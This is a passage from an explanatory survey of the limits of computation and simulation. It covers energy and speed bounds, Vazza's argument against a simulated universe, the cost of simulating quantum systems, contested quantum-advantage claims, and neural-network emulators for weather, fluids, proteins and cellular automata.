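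A real machine could not avoid erasure completely, because correcting a random error requires discarding the information about what went wrong. Reversible hardware also has to run slowly to limit the energy lost to friction and electrical resistance. Still, the figure of 3 × 10²² watts is a minimum for only one way of computing, and no known physical law requires every computer to use that much power.

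### The most operations per second

Even a computer that produced no heat would have a maximum speed. To perform an operation, it has to change from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least πħ/2E to do this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The maximum speed is therefore

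operations per second = 2E/(πħ)

or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. E is the energy the computer contains, which it does not have to use up. By this limit alone, 10⁴³ operations per second requires only about 1.7 billion joules, the energy in 50 litres of petrol. Heat is a much more serious obstacle to the molecular brain simulation than speed.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this bound to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass were available as energy (E = mc²), it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. Its temperature would be about a billion degrees.

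Such a computer would be of limited use for a calculation in which every step depends on the one before, because its enormous total speed comes from many bits working in parallel. Each bit can change about 10¹⁹ times per second, or billions of times before a signal can cross the machine. Compressing the kilogram into a black hole would bring the parts close enough together to work in sequence, but the memory would shrink to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

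*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel calculations and a billion for serial ones. The reduced limit for parallel calculations, about 10⁴⁷ operations per second, is still more than enough for the molecular brain simulation.

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applied the same reasoning to the observable universe over its whole history. According to the summary of his result in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015), the universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits.

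These limits allow very large simulations when the work grows as a fixed power of the system's size. Dividing the lowest ten kilometres of the Earth's atmosphere into cubic millimetres gives about 5 × 10²⁷ cells. Simulating them in real time, with 10,000 steps for each simulated second, would take 5 × 10³¹ cell updates per second. That is at least 50 trillion times what Frontier could do, but far below the limit for one kilogram of matter.

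A computer as large and old as the universe could perform about 10¹²⁰ operations, which is slightly less than 2⁴⁰⁰, so it could not try every setting of 400 binary variables. Frontier could try every setting of about 84 in a year if each setting took one operation. Problems that can be solved only by exhaustive search are therefore out of reach at a few hundred variables, however advanced the technology. Physical simulations can face the same obstacle because the information needed to describe a quantum state can grow exponentially with the size of the system.

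### The energy to simulate the Earth or the universe

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, used similar limits to argue that nobody in a universe like ours could be simulating it. He began with the Bekenstein bound, the most information that a region of radius R and energy E can contain:

I = 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

He assumed that the simulator has to store this many bits and use the energy given by Landauer's limit for each. He used a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, that of the faint microwave radiation that fills space.

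| Simulated system | Smallest detail (metres) | Bits | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² |
| Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

Encoding the full universe would take about 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy it contains. Encoding the Earth would require converting a whole cluster of several hundred thousand stars into energy, and Vazza assumes that every further time step needs about the same amount again. Multiplying the Bekenstein bound by Landauer's minimum energy per bit and dividing by the object's energy E gives the ratio 2πkTR/(ħc), where R is the object's radius. At 2.7 kelvin, encoding any object with a radius above about a seventh of a millimetre this way would therefore take more energy than the object contains. Vazza's version of the ratio mistakenly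 uses the object's energy in place of its radius, but this does not affect his totals.

The low-resolution version only has to agree with existing observations. Vazza set its smallest detail to the wavelength of the most energetic neutrinos detected after passing through the Earth. Storing this version would take only as much energy as the sun gives off in about two minutes, but he rejects it because it would run too slowly. At this resolution, each time step lasts 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, and even a black hole used as a computer would take from about one million to 100 million years to simulate one second. He finds that simulating one second would take at most a few hours if steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds were enough.

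Vazza's energy figures depend on two questionable assumptions. The first is that simulating a region takes as much information as the region could possibly contain, which is the amount given by the Bekenstein bound. The Earth consists of about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so recording 100 bits for each atom would take 10⁵² bits, 10²³ times fewer than Vazza's figure for the full Earth. He replies that a simulation that is error-free at every scale probably needs far more information than a description at one scale. The second assumption is that the computer must erase every bit. Vazza acknowledges reversible computing in a footnote, but says that AND gates and error correction make erasure unavoidable. However, Bennett's method removes the need for erasure at AND gates, and the energy needed for error correction depends on how many errors occur.

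Other critics object to what Vazza chose to simulate. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* calls his paper technically impressive but says that it does not address the basic premise of Bostrom's argument. The post announces a published reply by Edge and Brown (2026). In 2003, Bostrom had proposed simulating human minds and only as much of their surroundings as they would notice. He estimated that simulating all of human history this way would take about 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, a tiny fraction of what Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could do in a second. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View* similarly suggests calculating events only when they affect an observer.

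The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* (2025) points out that Vazza knows nothing about physics unlike our own. Vazza accepts this. He also tried random values for the constants of nature to look for universes that could simulate our Earth at low resolution, and found some combinations that worked. In a social media post, Vazza (2026) stood by his result and joked that the two sides could accuse each other of missing the point forever.

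The slowness of Vazza's low-resolution Earth is a weak argument against the idea that we live in a simulation, because people inside one could not tell how long each of their seconds took to compute. The same slowness would make the simulation useless for forecasting events on the real Earth, because they would be over long before the simulation finished computing them. But forecasters would hardly ever need to follow individual neutrinos through the planet, and the computing required falls steeply with coarser detail.

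## What quantum systems cost to simulate, with and without quantum computers

Simulating twice as many stars or molecules classically takes about twice as much memory, but adding a single particle to an exact simulation of a quantum system can double the memory needed. Physicists therefore use compressed descriptions where they can, and hope that quantum computers will handle the systems that can't be described this way.

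### Why each particle doubles the description

An electron's spin can point up or down, and these two states can be labeled 0 and 1. Two classical particles with two states each are in one of four arrangements, 00, 01, 10 or 11, so two bits can describe them. Two quantum particles can be in a superposition of all four, so a complete description needs a complex number, called an amplitude, for each arrangement. The square of the amplitude's size is the probability of finding that arrangement. The probabilities alone are not enough to predict the system's future, because amplitudes with opposite signs can cancel as it evolves. A system of n particles has 2ⁿ arrangements, so describing it takes 2ⁿ amplitudes.

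For 50 particles this comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which take up about 18 petabytes at 16 bytes each. A 2026 paper listed among the references of *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (2026) describes a simulation of 50 qubits, the two-state units of a quantum computer, on Europe's first exascale supercomputer. The program saved memory by storing the amplitudes less precisely. Ten more qubits would still require about a thousand times as much memory. A system of 300 particles has 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, which is more than Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits the observable universe can hold.

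### Compressing a quantum state

Many quantum states have much shorter descriptions. If 50 particles are independent of each other, 100 numbers are enough to describe their state, two amplitudes for each particle. The amplitude of any arrangement is the product of the matching amplitudes, one from each particle.

Entangled particles cannot be described separately. Suppose two particles have equal amplitudes for 00 and 11 and none for 01 and 10. If each particle had its own amplitudes for 0 and 1, all four would have to be nonzero to produce 00 and 11, but then 01 and 10 would have nonzero amplitudes too.

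Tensor networks, which the physicist Joseph Tindall likens to compressed computer files in an interview in The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists solve difficult quantum problem using ordinary computers*, are descriptions of quantum states that work well when there is little entanglement. The simplest kind describes a row of particles. For any cut that divides the row in two, the state is a sum of χ terms, each combining one state of the left part with one of the right. Independent particles need only one term, and the entangled pair above needs two. A cut through the middle of 50 particles can need up to 2²⁵ terms, about 34 million.

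The network gives each particle two tables of χ by χ numbers, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. To find the amplitude of an arrangement, a program picks the matching table for each particle and multiplies the tables in order. For n particles, the tables contain about 2nχ² numbers in total. With χ = 100, describing 50 particles takes about a million numbers instead of about 10¹⁵.

Entanglement usually grows rapidly as a system evolves, which is why such simulations are typically hard for classical computers, according to *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026). Each additional bit of entanglement across a cut doubles the minimum χ, and the work per step grows as χ³. If the entanglement increases by one bit per microsecond, the work per step grows eightfold every microsecond. A computer eight times as fast then extends the forecast by only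 one microsecond, much as better measurement adds only a fixed time to a forecast of a chaotic system.

### Simulating one quantum system with another

In 1982 Richard Feynman proposed simulating quantum systems with a computer made of quantum parts. Such a computer can represent a state with 2⁵⁰ amplitudes using fifty qubits, without storing each amplitude as a number. In 1996 Seth Lloyd showed that it can efficiently simulate any system in which each interaction involves only a few particles.

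His method splits the evolution into short steps. The Hamiltonian H, which specifies a system's energy and how the system changes, is a sum of terms H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₘ, one for each interaction. A quantum computer can easily imitate a single interaction, because this takes only a few operations on a few qubits. But imitating H₁ for the full time t and then H₂ for the full time gives the wrong answer, because the order matters, just as tipping a book forwards and then turning it to the left leaves it in a different position from turning it first and then tipping it.

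The order in which the interactions are applied matters little if the steps are short. If a simulation of time t is divided into r rounds, and each round applies every interaction for a time t/r, the error per round is proportional to (t/r)², so the total error is proportional to t²/r. To keep the total error below ε, r has to grow as t²/ε. Simulating twice as much time to the same accuracy therefore takes four times as many rounds.

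Berry, Ahokas and colleagues reduced this growth in *Efficient quantum algorithms for simulating sparse Hamiltonians* (2007). If each round applies the interactions in order for half a step and then in reverse order for another half step, the largest errors cancel and the work grows as t^1.5. More elaborate sequences reduce the growth to t^(1 + 1/(2k)) for any whole number k, but the work also contains a factor of 25ᵏ.

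The best general methods now need a number of operations roughly proportional to

τ + log(1/ε)

where τ is the time multiplied by the size of the Hamiltonian. Without this factor, one could make any simulation look faster by doubling all the energies and halving the time. Because the two terms are added, a more accurate answer costs little. *Exponential improvement in precision for simulating sparse Hamiltonians* (2013) proved that general methods cannot depend much less on the error than this. They cannot depend less on the time either.

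### The no-fast-forwarding theorem

Fast-forwarding means simulating a quantum system for time t with resources that grow much more slowly than t. Berry and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every system, because for some systems the number of times a program must look up entries of the Hamiltonian grows at least in proportion to t.

The proof uses the parity of a string of N bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. An ordinary computer has to look at all N bits, because any unread bit could change the answer. A quantum computer can examine several bits in superposition, but it still needs at least N/2 lookups to find the parity reliably.

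Berry and colleagues designed a quantum system that finds the parity as it evolves:

1. A particle moves along two parallel tracks, each with stations numbered from 0 to N. It starts at station 0 on the upper track.
2. Each bit determines the links between two neighbouring stations. If the bit is 0, the links run straight along each track. If it is 1, they cross over, so the particle changes tracks.
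3. The strengths of the links are such that the particle is certain to be at station N at time π.

For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the particle switches to the lower track, stays there, returns to the upper track, and switches to the lower track again. It ends there because the number of 1s is odd.

Simulating this system up to time π therefore determines the parity. Finding the parity takes at least N/2 bit lookups, and each lookup of the Hamiltonian gives information about at most two bits, so the simulation needs at least N/4 lookups of the Hamiltonian. The Hamiltonian's size is N/2, so τ is πN/2, and the number of lookups must grow at least in proportion to τ.

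This result rules out only a universal shortcut, as does the proof that no program can outrun every other program. Berry and colleagues note that an individual system may have structure that makes it easier to simulate. But *Hamiltonian simulation for low-energy states with optimal time dependence* (2024) proves that no general speed-up is possible for low-energy states.

Physicists usually know the Hamiltonian and do not have to look up unknown bits, but simulating every system for very long times still appears to be hard. Atia and Aharonov (2016) showed in *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements* that if quantum computers could simulate every physically realisable system for an exponentially long time with only polynomial work, they could also solve every problem in PSPACE efficiently. Hardly any computer scientist believes that they can do this, but no one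 has proved it impossible.

### Quantum systems that do have shortcuts

The simplest exception is a set of spins that turn independently in a magnetic field. If each spin turns once per second, it points in the same direction after 1,000,000.25 seconds as after 0.25 seconds. Atia and Aharonov showed that quantum computers can also fast-forward a much larger class of systems, in which the order of the interactions makes no difference, and systems of non-interacting electrons.

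They also found a less obvious example, based on Peter Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers. It uses a system in which each step multiplies a number by y and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. A computer can combine a million such steps into one by repeatedly squaring y, about 20 times, as in the shortcut for powers of 2.

Atia and Aharonov proved that a quantum system can be fast-forwarded efficiently if and only if its energy can be measured efficiently and very precisely. This is because a state with a definite energy E changes only in its phase, which rotates at a rate proportional to E. Someone who knows E precisely enough can calculate the phase at a distant time directly. Predicting the phase a thousand times further ahead requires knowing E a thousand times more precisely, so fast-forwarding is efficient only if this added precision takes little extra computation.

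*Fast-forwarding quantum evolution* (Gu, Somma and Şahinoğlu, 2021) added further exceptions. Quantum computers can simulate exponentially long times for some systems of spins whose Hamiltonian stays the same when any two spins swap places. They can also save some work, though less, on certain systems at low energy in which a single state minimises the energy of every interaction. Nobody has a general physical criterion for telling which systems have such shortcuts.

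### Many quantum processors at once

The parity proof leaves open whether a large parallel computer could simulate the system faster than the system evolves. A computer with N processors can look up all N bits at once, though the total number of lookups stays the same.

Chia, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation*, replaced parity with the task of applying a scrambling function to a number, then to the result, and so on. Parallel processors cannot divide up this task because each application needs the previous result. Chia and colleagues constructed quantum systems that carry out such a chain of applications as they evolve, and concluded that simulating them for time t takes a number of successive steps at least proportional to t.

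This holds without unproved assumptions if the scrambling function is a black box that the computer can only query. For fully described systems in which each interaction involves only a few particles, the proof assumes that certain cryptographic functions are hard to speed up, and the bound is weaker by a factor that depends on the number of particles. The conclusion also applies to simulators that are not ordinary quantum computers, such as another physical system with interactions between neighbours.

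Such systems come closer to Wolfram's idea of irreducibility than anything proved about Rule 30, because even unlimited parallel hardware could not predict them much faster than they run. But Chia and colleagues designed them for this purpose, and the result does not apply to any particular natural material. Parallel processors can still help with accuracy. *Parallel Quantum Algorithm for Hamiltonian Simulation* (2021) describes a method whose number of successive steps grows only as log log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error.

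### Samples instead of the whole state

Measuring 50 qubits gives 50 bits, not the state's 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, and destroys the superposition, so learning more requires preparing the state and running the simulation again. Estimating a probability near one half to within about one percentage point takes roughly 2,500 runs. As *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) explains, a useful simulation therefore has to aim at a classical output, such as the average value of some property at a given time.

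This is less of a restriction for predicting quantum experiments, because a real experiment also gives only samples. Preparing the starting state on the quantum computer can be a greater problem, and may be very hard if it is the lowest-energy state of a complicated material.

The restriction matters more when a quantum computer is used to simulate a classical system such as a fluid. Yeung's turbulence simulation had a grid of 2⁴⁵ points, so the amplitudes of 45 qubits could hold one number for each point. But reading them all out would take at least 2⁴⁵ operations, and chaos causes a further difficulty.

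### Turbulence and chaos

Lewis, Eidenbenz and colleagues (*Limitations for Quantum Algorithms to Solve Turbulent and Chaotic Systems*, 2023) proved that the work needed to follow a chaotic system in this way grows exponentially with time. The proof starts from the fact that quantum operations can never make two states easier to tell apart. Reliably distinguishing two states with an overlap of 1 − ε, where an overlap of 1 means they are identical, takes a number of copies proportional to 1/ε.

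A quantum algorithm that turns copies of a chaotic system's starting state into its state at a much later time must use many copies. If a few were enough, one could run the algorithm on two almost identical starting states and easily tell the results apart, which would contradict the limit. Since ε is proportional to the square of the distance between the two starting points, the number of copies grows as e^(2λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If errors double every day, each further day takes four times as many copies, and ten days take about a million times as many.

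An ordinary computer avoids this difficulty, as in the pinball example, because it stores the starting values as digits, which it can read and copy. A quantum computer could also work with the digits, but it would then have to process every value separately and lose the exponential saving in memory. The theorem concerns the number of copies of a quantum starting state, so it rules out this saving for long chaotic forecasts but does not show that chaotic systems are hard to compute in general.

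The proof also assumes that the output must represent the whole solution, that the values do not grow exponentially, and that the chaotic region surrounds the origin. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that finding only a fluid's average speed may be much easier, because it may not require following the turbulence.

Quantum algorithms are better suited to some equations that are not chaotic. An earlier algorithm handles an equation containing u² by treating u², u³ and so on as extra variables, which gives an infinite list of linear equations that it cuts off at some point. It is efficient when friction is strong enough compared with the terms containing products. Lewis and colleagues express this condition as R < 1, where R is the ratio of the strength of those terms to that of friction. They proved that for any R of at least 1, there are equations for which no quantum algorithm can efficiently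 output the solution as a quantum state, although other equations in this range remain easy.

### An exponential speed-up for springs

Quantum computers have an exponential advantage in simulating one kind of classical system, masses connected by springs. *Exponential quantum speedup in simulating coupled classical oscillators* (Babbush, Berry and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient quantum algorithm for simulating 2ⁿ such masses.

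They used the masses' velocities and the stretching of the springs, each multiplied by a suitable constant, as amplitudes. The squares of these quantities add up to the total energy, which stays constant, just as the probabilities in a quantum state always add up to 1. With this choice, Newton's equation for the masses takes the form of the Schrödinger equation, which quantum computers are good at simulating. Two states that start close together also stay the same distance apart in these units, so the difficulty with chaos does not arise.

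For 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) masses, the state takes about 120 qubits plus some working memory. The algorithm saves memory and work per step, but it does not fast-forward the system, since the work grows with n and roughly in proportion to the number of oscillations. Babbush and colleagues proved that any classical algorithm that can only look up masses and spring constants needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case to estimate the kinetic energy of a chosen group of masses. They also showed that every problem quantum computers solve efficiently can be translated into a question about such springs.

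The advantage disappears if someone wants the position of every mass. It also requires a short program that can supply the masses, the spring constants and the starting state. A real bridge with a separately measured value at every joint would not meet this requirement, because loading the data alone would take as long as a classical calculation. *Quantum Simulation of Coupled Harmonic Oscillators* (2026) reports a small implementation whose use of computing resources grew as the theory predicts, but it prepared the starting states from classical data, so it did not test that part of the speed-up.

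Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports a proof of a related conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. According to this result, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads of its input than a classical computer only if the problem has some structure. Measurements of an irregular system may lack useful structure.

### D-Wave's magnets

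Several companies claim that their quantum machines have already simulated systems that classical computers cannot. In *Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), King, Nocera and colleagues used a D-Wave machine whose qubits are superconducting circuits that behave like tiny magnets. They arranged them in spin glasses of up to 567 qubits, drove these rapidly through a phase transition and measured their final states. They concluded that no known classical method could match the machine's accuracy in a reasonable time.

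The argument relied on the entanglement between two halves of these systems, which grows with the area of the boundary between them. Cutting a cube of L by L by L magnets in half creates a boundary of about L² magnets, so a tensor network may need a χ that grows exponentially with L². This grows more slowly than 2 to the power L³, but it still makes large cubes impractical.

About a year after King and colleagues first released their results, Tindall and colleagues replied with *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (2025). Their method, belief propagation, approximates the influence of the rest of the network on each tensor by passing messages between neighbouring tensors. The amount of computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of magnets, and some calculations ran on a laptop. *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale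 Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics* (Mauron and Carleo, 2025) instead uses a formula with adjustable parameters to represent the amplitudes, an approach that entanglement does not directly limit. For up to 128 magnets in a diamond lattice, the errors in the correlations stayed below 7 per cent, which Mauron and Carleo say matches or exceeds the precision of existing quantum hardware.

D-Wave's researchers answered Tindall's team in a *Comment on* the tensor-network paper (2025). They called the new methods a significant improvement and accepted that the methods' errors were sometimes smaller than the machine's, but said the team had reproduced only a small subset of their results. The original claim also covered magnets whose connections have no two- or three-dimensional layout, and the tensor-network paper did not simulate those. *Science* published that paper in 2026, and Hernández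 (2026), in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks*, reported that classical computation is more accurate than the quantum machine for some spin glasses. D-Wave's claim therefore no longer holds for all the systems it covered, but classical simulations have not matched the machine on all of them.

### Google's echoes

In October 2025 Google announced an experiment on its Willow chip, which has qubits in a two-dimensional grid. The chip runs a random sequence of operations, disturbs one qubit, runs the sequence backwards and measures how much the disturbance has changed another qubit. This tests a quantum version of the butterfly effect. In the harder version, the chip runs the sequence forwards and backwards twice, so that the many paths by which the disturbance spreads interfere with each other.

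According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), Google's team estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would take about 3.2 years to simulate each of the largest circuits, which had 65 qubits. The quantum chip took 2.1 hours, which by that estimate makes it about 13,000 times faster.

Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*, tested the method that had succeeded against D-Wave. They found that Google's circuits create so much entanglement that the states hardly compress, and that the chip's dense grid makes message passing inaccurate. All five authors work at Google, so attempts by independent groups would be stronger evidence.

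Classical methods have made progress on easier versions of the problem. *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (2026) gives an efficient method for both the single and the double echo when the qubits form a single row. *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026) proves a similar result for the single echo. Certain quantities in chaotic quantum systems can therefore be easy to compute, but neither paper covers Willow's two-dimensional grid.

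### Where the contest stood at the end of 2026

Claims of quantum advantage for one-dimensional systems have been the easiest to overturn. The company Q-CTRL used an IBM processor to simulate electrons hopping along a row of 60 sites in under three minutes, and claimed a roughly 3,000-fold speed-up over a classical calculation that took more than 160 hours. In June 2026, *Pushing the Classical Frontier of 1D Fermi-Hubbard Quench Dynamics* (2026) reduced the advantage to a factor of about 36 by exploiting symmetries of the system and using graphics processors. By August, *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models'* (2026) had reported a classical simulation that ran faster than the quantum processor. Most of the original gap came from a poor choice of classical method, since classical hardware did not become thousands of times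 faster in the meantime.

Better classical methods have also narrowed other claims of quantum advantage, including one based on an IBM experiment with 127 qubits, according to *QSim-Arena* (2026), a November overview. The overview also lists newer claims based on simulations of electrons on two-dimensional grids, which used 56 trapped ions or 72 superconducting qubits. In July, IBM claimed an advantage in three experiments and challenged others to disprove it (Greene, *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, 2026). One experiment, with the University of Chicago, sampled the output of a circuit instead of simulating a physical system, and later studies have extended what classical computers can do on that task too (Exame, *Como a IBM checou o resultado de um cálculo quântico*, 2026).

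Google's two-dimensional echo experiment was the strongest of these claims at the end of 2026, since no published classical method had reproduced it. But its circuits were random, and a chip that outpaces Frontier on random circuits may not outpace it in simulating a material that chemists or engineers want to understand. Errors also accumulate with every operation on all these machines, which limits how far ahead they can simulate. Error-corrected quantum computers would remove this limit, but *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* describes finding the point at which they would overtake the best classical methods as a key open challenge.

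## Whether trained neural networks can replace step-by-step simulation

An emulator is a statistical model, usually a neural network, trained to reproduce the results of a simulation or the behaviour of an observed system. It learns from examples what usually follows what, rather than applying a known rule. If it can skip most of the steps in between, it may work as a shortcut even where nobody knows a formula.

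### Where the savings come from

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a network to forecast the weather, engineers give it the state of the atmosphere at one moment, compare its output with the state six hours later, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions with different dates, the network can make a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, using the output of each step as the input to the next.

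According to *MAUSAM* (2025), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, AIFS, on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018, then on its own operational data. AIFS takes six-hour steps, while a conventional model advances by minutes and needs over a thousand steps for a ten-day forecast. AIFS also stores only temperature, wind, humidity and a few other quantities, at 13 levels of the atmosphere and on a grid with points about 30 km apart. ECMWF's conventional model has 137 levels and a 9 km grid.

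AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional system, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025). That comparison covers only running the forecast, but most of an emulator's computation goes into training it and producing the training data. If an engineer has to run 10,000 simulations to train an emulator, it saves no computation until it has replaced more than 10,000 others. Weather services pass that point easily because they run 51 forecasts twice a day, or more than 37,000 a year.

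Weather emulators still depend on conventional models. ECMWF made the reconstruction of past weather by combining observations with a conventional model, and most emulators get their starting states from a similar procedure.

### Weather, the best-tested case

In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast made neural-network emulators a serious rival to conventional weather forecasting. In its developers' tests, it was more accurate than the best single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. ECMWF put its own neural-network model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and added a 51-member ensemble version that July.

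Whether a neural network forecasts weather better than a conventional model depends on what is being forecast. ECMWF's *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS was clearly better than the conventional model for sunshine and for wind at 100 metres. AIFS was also better at forecasting moderate rain, but it predicted more than 10 mm of rain in a day too rarely. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found the conventional ensemble substantially better for wind at 10 metres, at least before statistical correction. In ECMWF's own tests, AIFS had done better in the tropics and the north, but not in the far south.

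Extremes are a harder test for emulators because the training data contain few of them and no future records. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues (not the team that estimated the two-week limit) reported that emulators underestimate how often records are broken and by how much, especially for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that the comparison with conventional models was unfair. Engineers usually train a single-forecast emulator to minimise its squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If 30 °C and 40 °C are equally likely, the best such forecast is 35 °C, even though 35 °C may be less likely than either. A conventional model calculates one possible course of the weather, so it can predict 40 °C.

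Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensemble forecasts of land temperatures in 2022 from two emulators, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with those from ECMWF's conventional ensemble. They counted a temperature as a record when it exceeded everything from 1979 to 2017 for that place, month and hour. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the conventional ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the emulators. In London in July 2022, the conventional ensemble still missed the record completely 12 hours ahead.

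Some of this advantage arose because the conventional ensemble's forecasts were too similar to one another. A standard statistical correction reduced its misses to between 9 and 16 per cent. The emulators still did better on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). Three days ahead, they improved this score by 21 to 24 per cent over the uncorrected ensemble, while the correction improved it by 14 per cent.

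Even the list of records is uncertain. One reconstruction of 2022 contains about 620,000 records and another about 800,000, but only about 320,000 appear in both. The emulators did clearly better on one reconstruction and had mixed results on the other. They also did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. These results cover one variable in one year, and Wessel and colleagues leave open whether emulators can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall.

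### Claimed speed-ups for fluids

Weather emulators are tested against conventional models that specialists have improved for decades. In other fields, neural networks have often been tested against weaker methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve the equations of fluids, or related equations, more efficiently than a standard method. They judged that 60 of these papers (79 per cent) had used a weak baseline for the comparison.

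Many papers compared a fast, rough emulator with a slow, accurate simulation, although a rougher simulation would also have been faster. In a two-dimensional flow, halving the resolution in each direction leaves a quarter of the grid points and about half the time steps, so the simulation runs about eight times as fast. Other papers compared their emulator with an inefficient standard method.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with better standard methods, and the standard method outperformed the neural network in seven. A claimed speed-up of 1,000 times fell to 7 times. An emulator supposedly 24 times faster than simulation was 10 times slower, and one supposedly up to 80 times faster was slightly slower. None of these figures includes the time needed to train the emulators.

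Failures also seem to go unpublished. Among 232 randomly chosen abstracts that reported results, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim excluded weather and stopped collecting papers in April 2023, so their review does not cover AIFS or more recent methods. It is still a good reason to measure any speed-up against the fastest simulation of equal accuracy.

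### Predicting where a protein ends up

Emulators such as AIFS still move through time, though in long steps. AlphaFold, which DeepMind presented in 2020, leaves out time altogether and predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence and similar sequences in other species. Two positions in the sequence that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein.

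Simulating how a protein folds means recalculating the forces on every atom about every two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). A protein that folds in a millisecond would take 500 billion steps, and AlphaFold predicts the final shape without performing any of them. This is possible because most natural proteins have a final shape that they reach from many different starting shapes. Similarly, anyone can predict, without calculating its path, that a marble in a bowl will come to rest at the bottom.

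AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape, but not how long folding takes or the sequence of intermediate shapes. A biologist who wants to know why a protein sometimes misfolds may need both. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram shows examples in which the predicted shape agrees well with experiments for simple structures but often much less well for complicated ones. He suspects that such networks mostly match pieces of known proteins and join them plausibly, but that they have also found regularities nobody knew about.

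AlphaFold shows that predicting the result of a complicated physical process does not always require simulating it. An emulator cannot use the same shortcut for Rule 30, because Rule 30 never settles into a final state that is the same for most starting rows.

### Networks trained on cellular automata

Cellular automata can be used to test whether a network has found a shortcut, because the exact answer is always available. Predicting one step is easy. In *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (2018), William Gilpin trained networks on random automata until they made no mistakes, and this worked for every rule he tried. For a rule like Rule 30, the network needs only the equivalent of a table with eight entries, but predicting a million steps this way means applying the table a million times, which is still step-by-step simulation.

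Predicting several steps at once is much harder. In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) tested whether networks could learn to predict the state of a random 32-by-32 board one to five steps later. They first worked out by hand the weights that let a small network do this perfectly. For each task, they then trained 64 networks of the same design from random weights, on a million boards each.

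Only 3 of the 64 small networks learned to predict one step, and none learned to predict two or more. Networks three times as wide usually succeeded for one step, and networks four times as wide usually succeeded for two. For three to five steps, even networks 24 times as wide failed more than half the time. In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024), Bibin and Dereventsov also never got a network of the smallest possible size to learn three steps. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) proposes a better building block for such networks, but tests it only on single steps.

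In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024), Burtsev gave a transformer a task in which it also had to work out the rule. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes all parts of its input at once in a fixed number of layers. The network saw ten successive rows of 20 cells and had to predict a later row. Each new cell depended on five cells in the previous row, which allows about 4.3 billion rules, and Burtsev tested the network only on rules absent from the training data. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) repeated the experiment with a stricter measure, the share of rows with every cell correct.

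| Steps ahead | Correct cells (Burtsev) | Completely correct rows (*Beyond Memorization*) | Layers needed (Burtsev) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 95% | 2 |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 4 |
| 3 | under 75% | under 25% | 7 |
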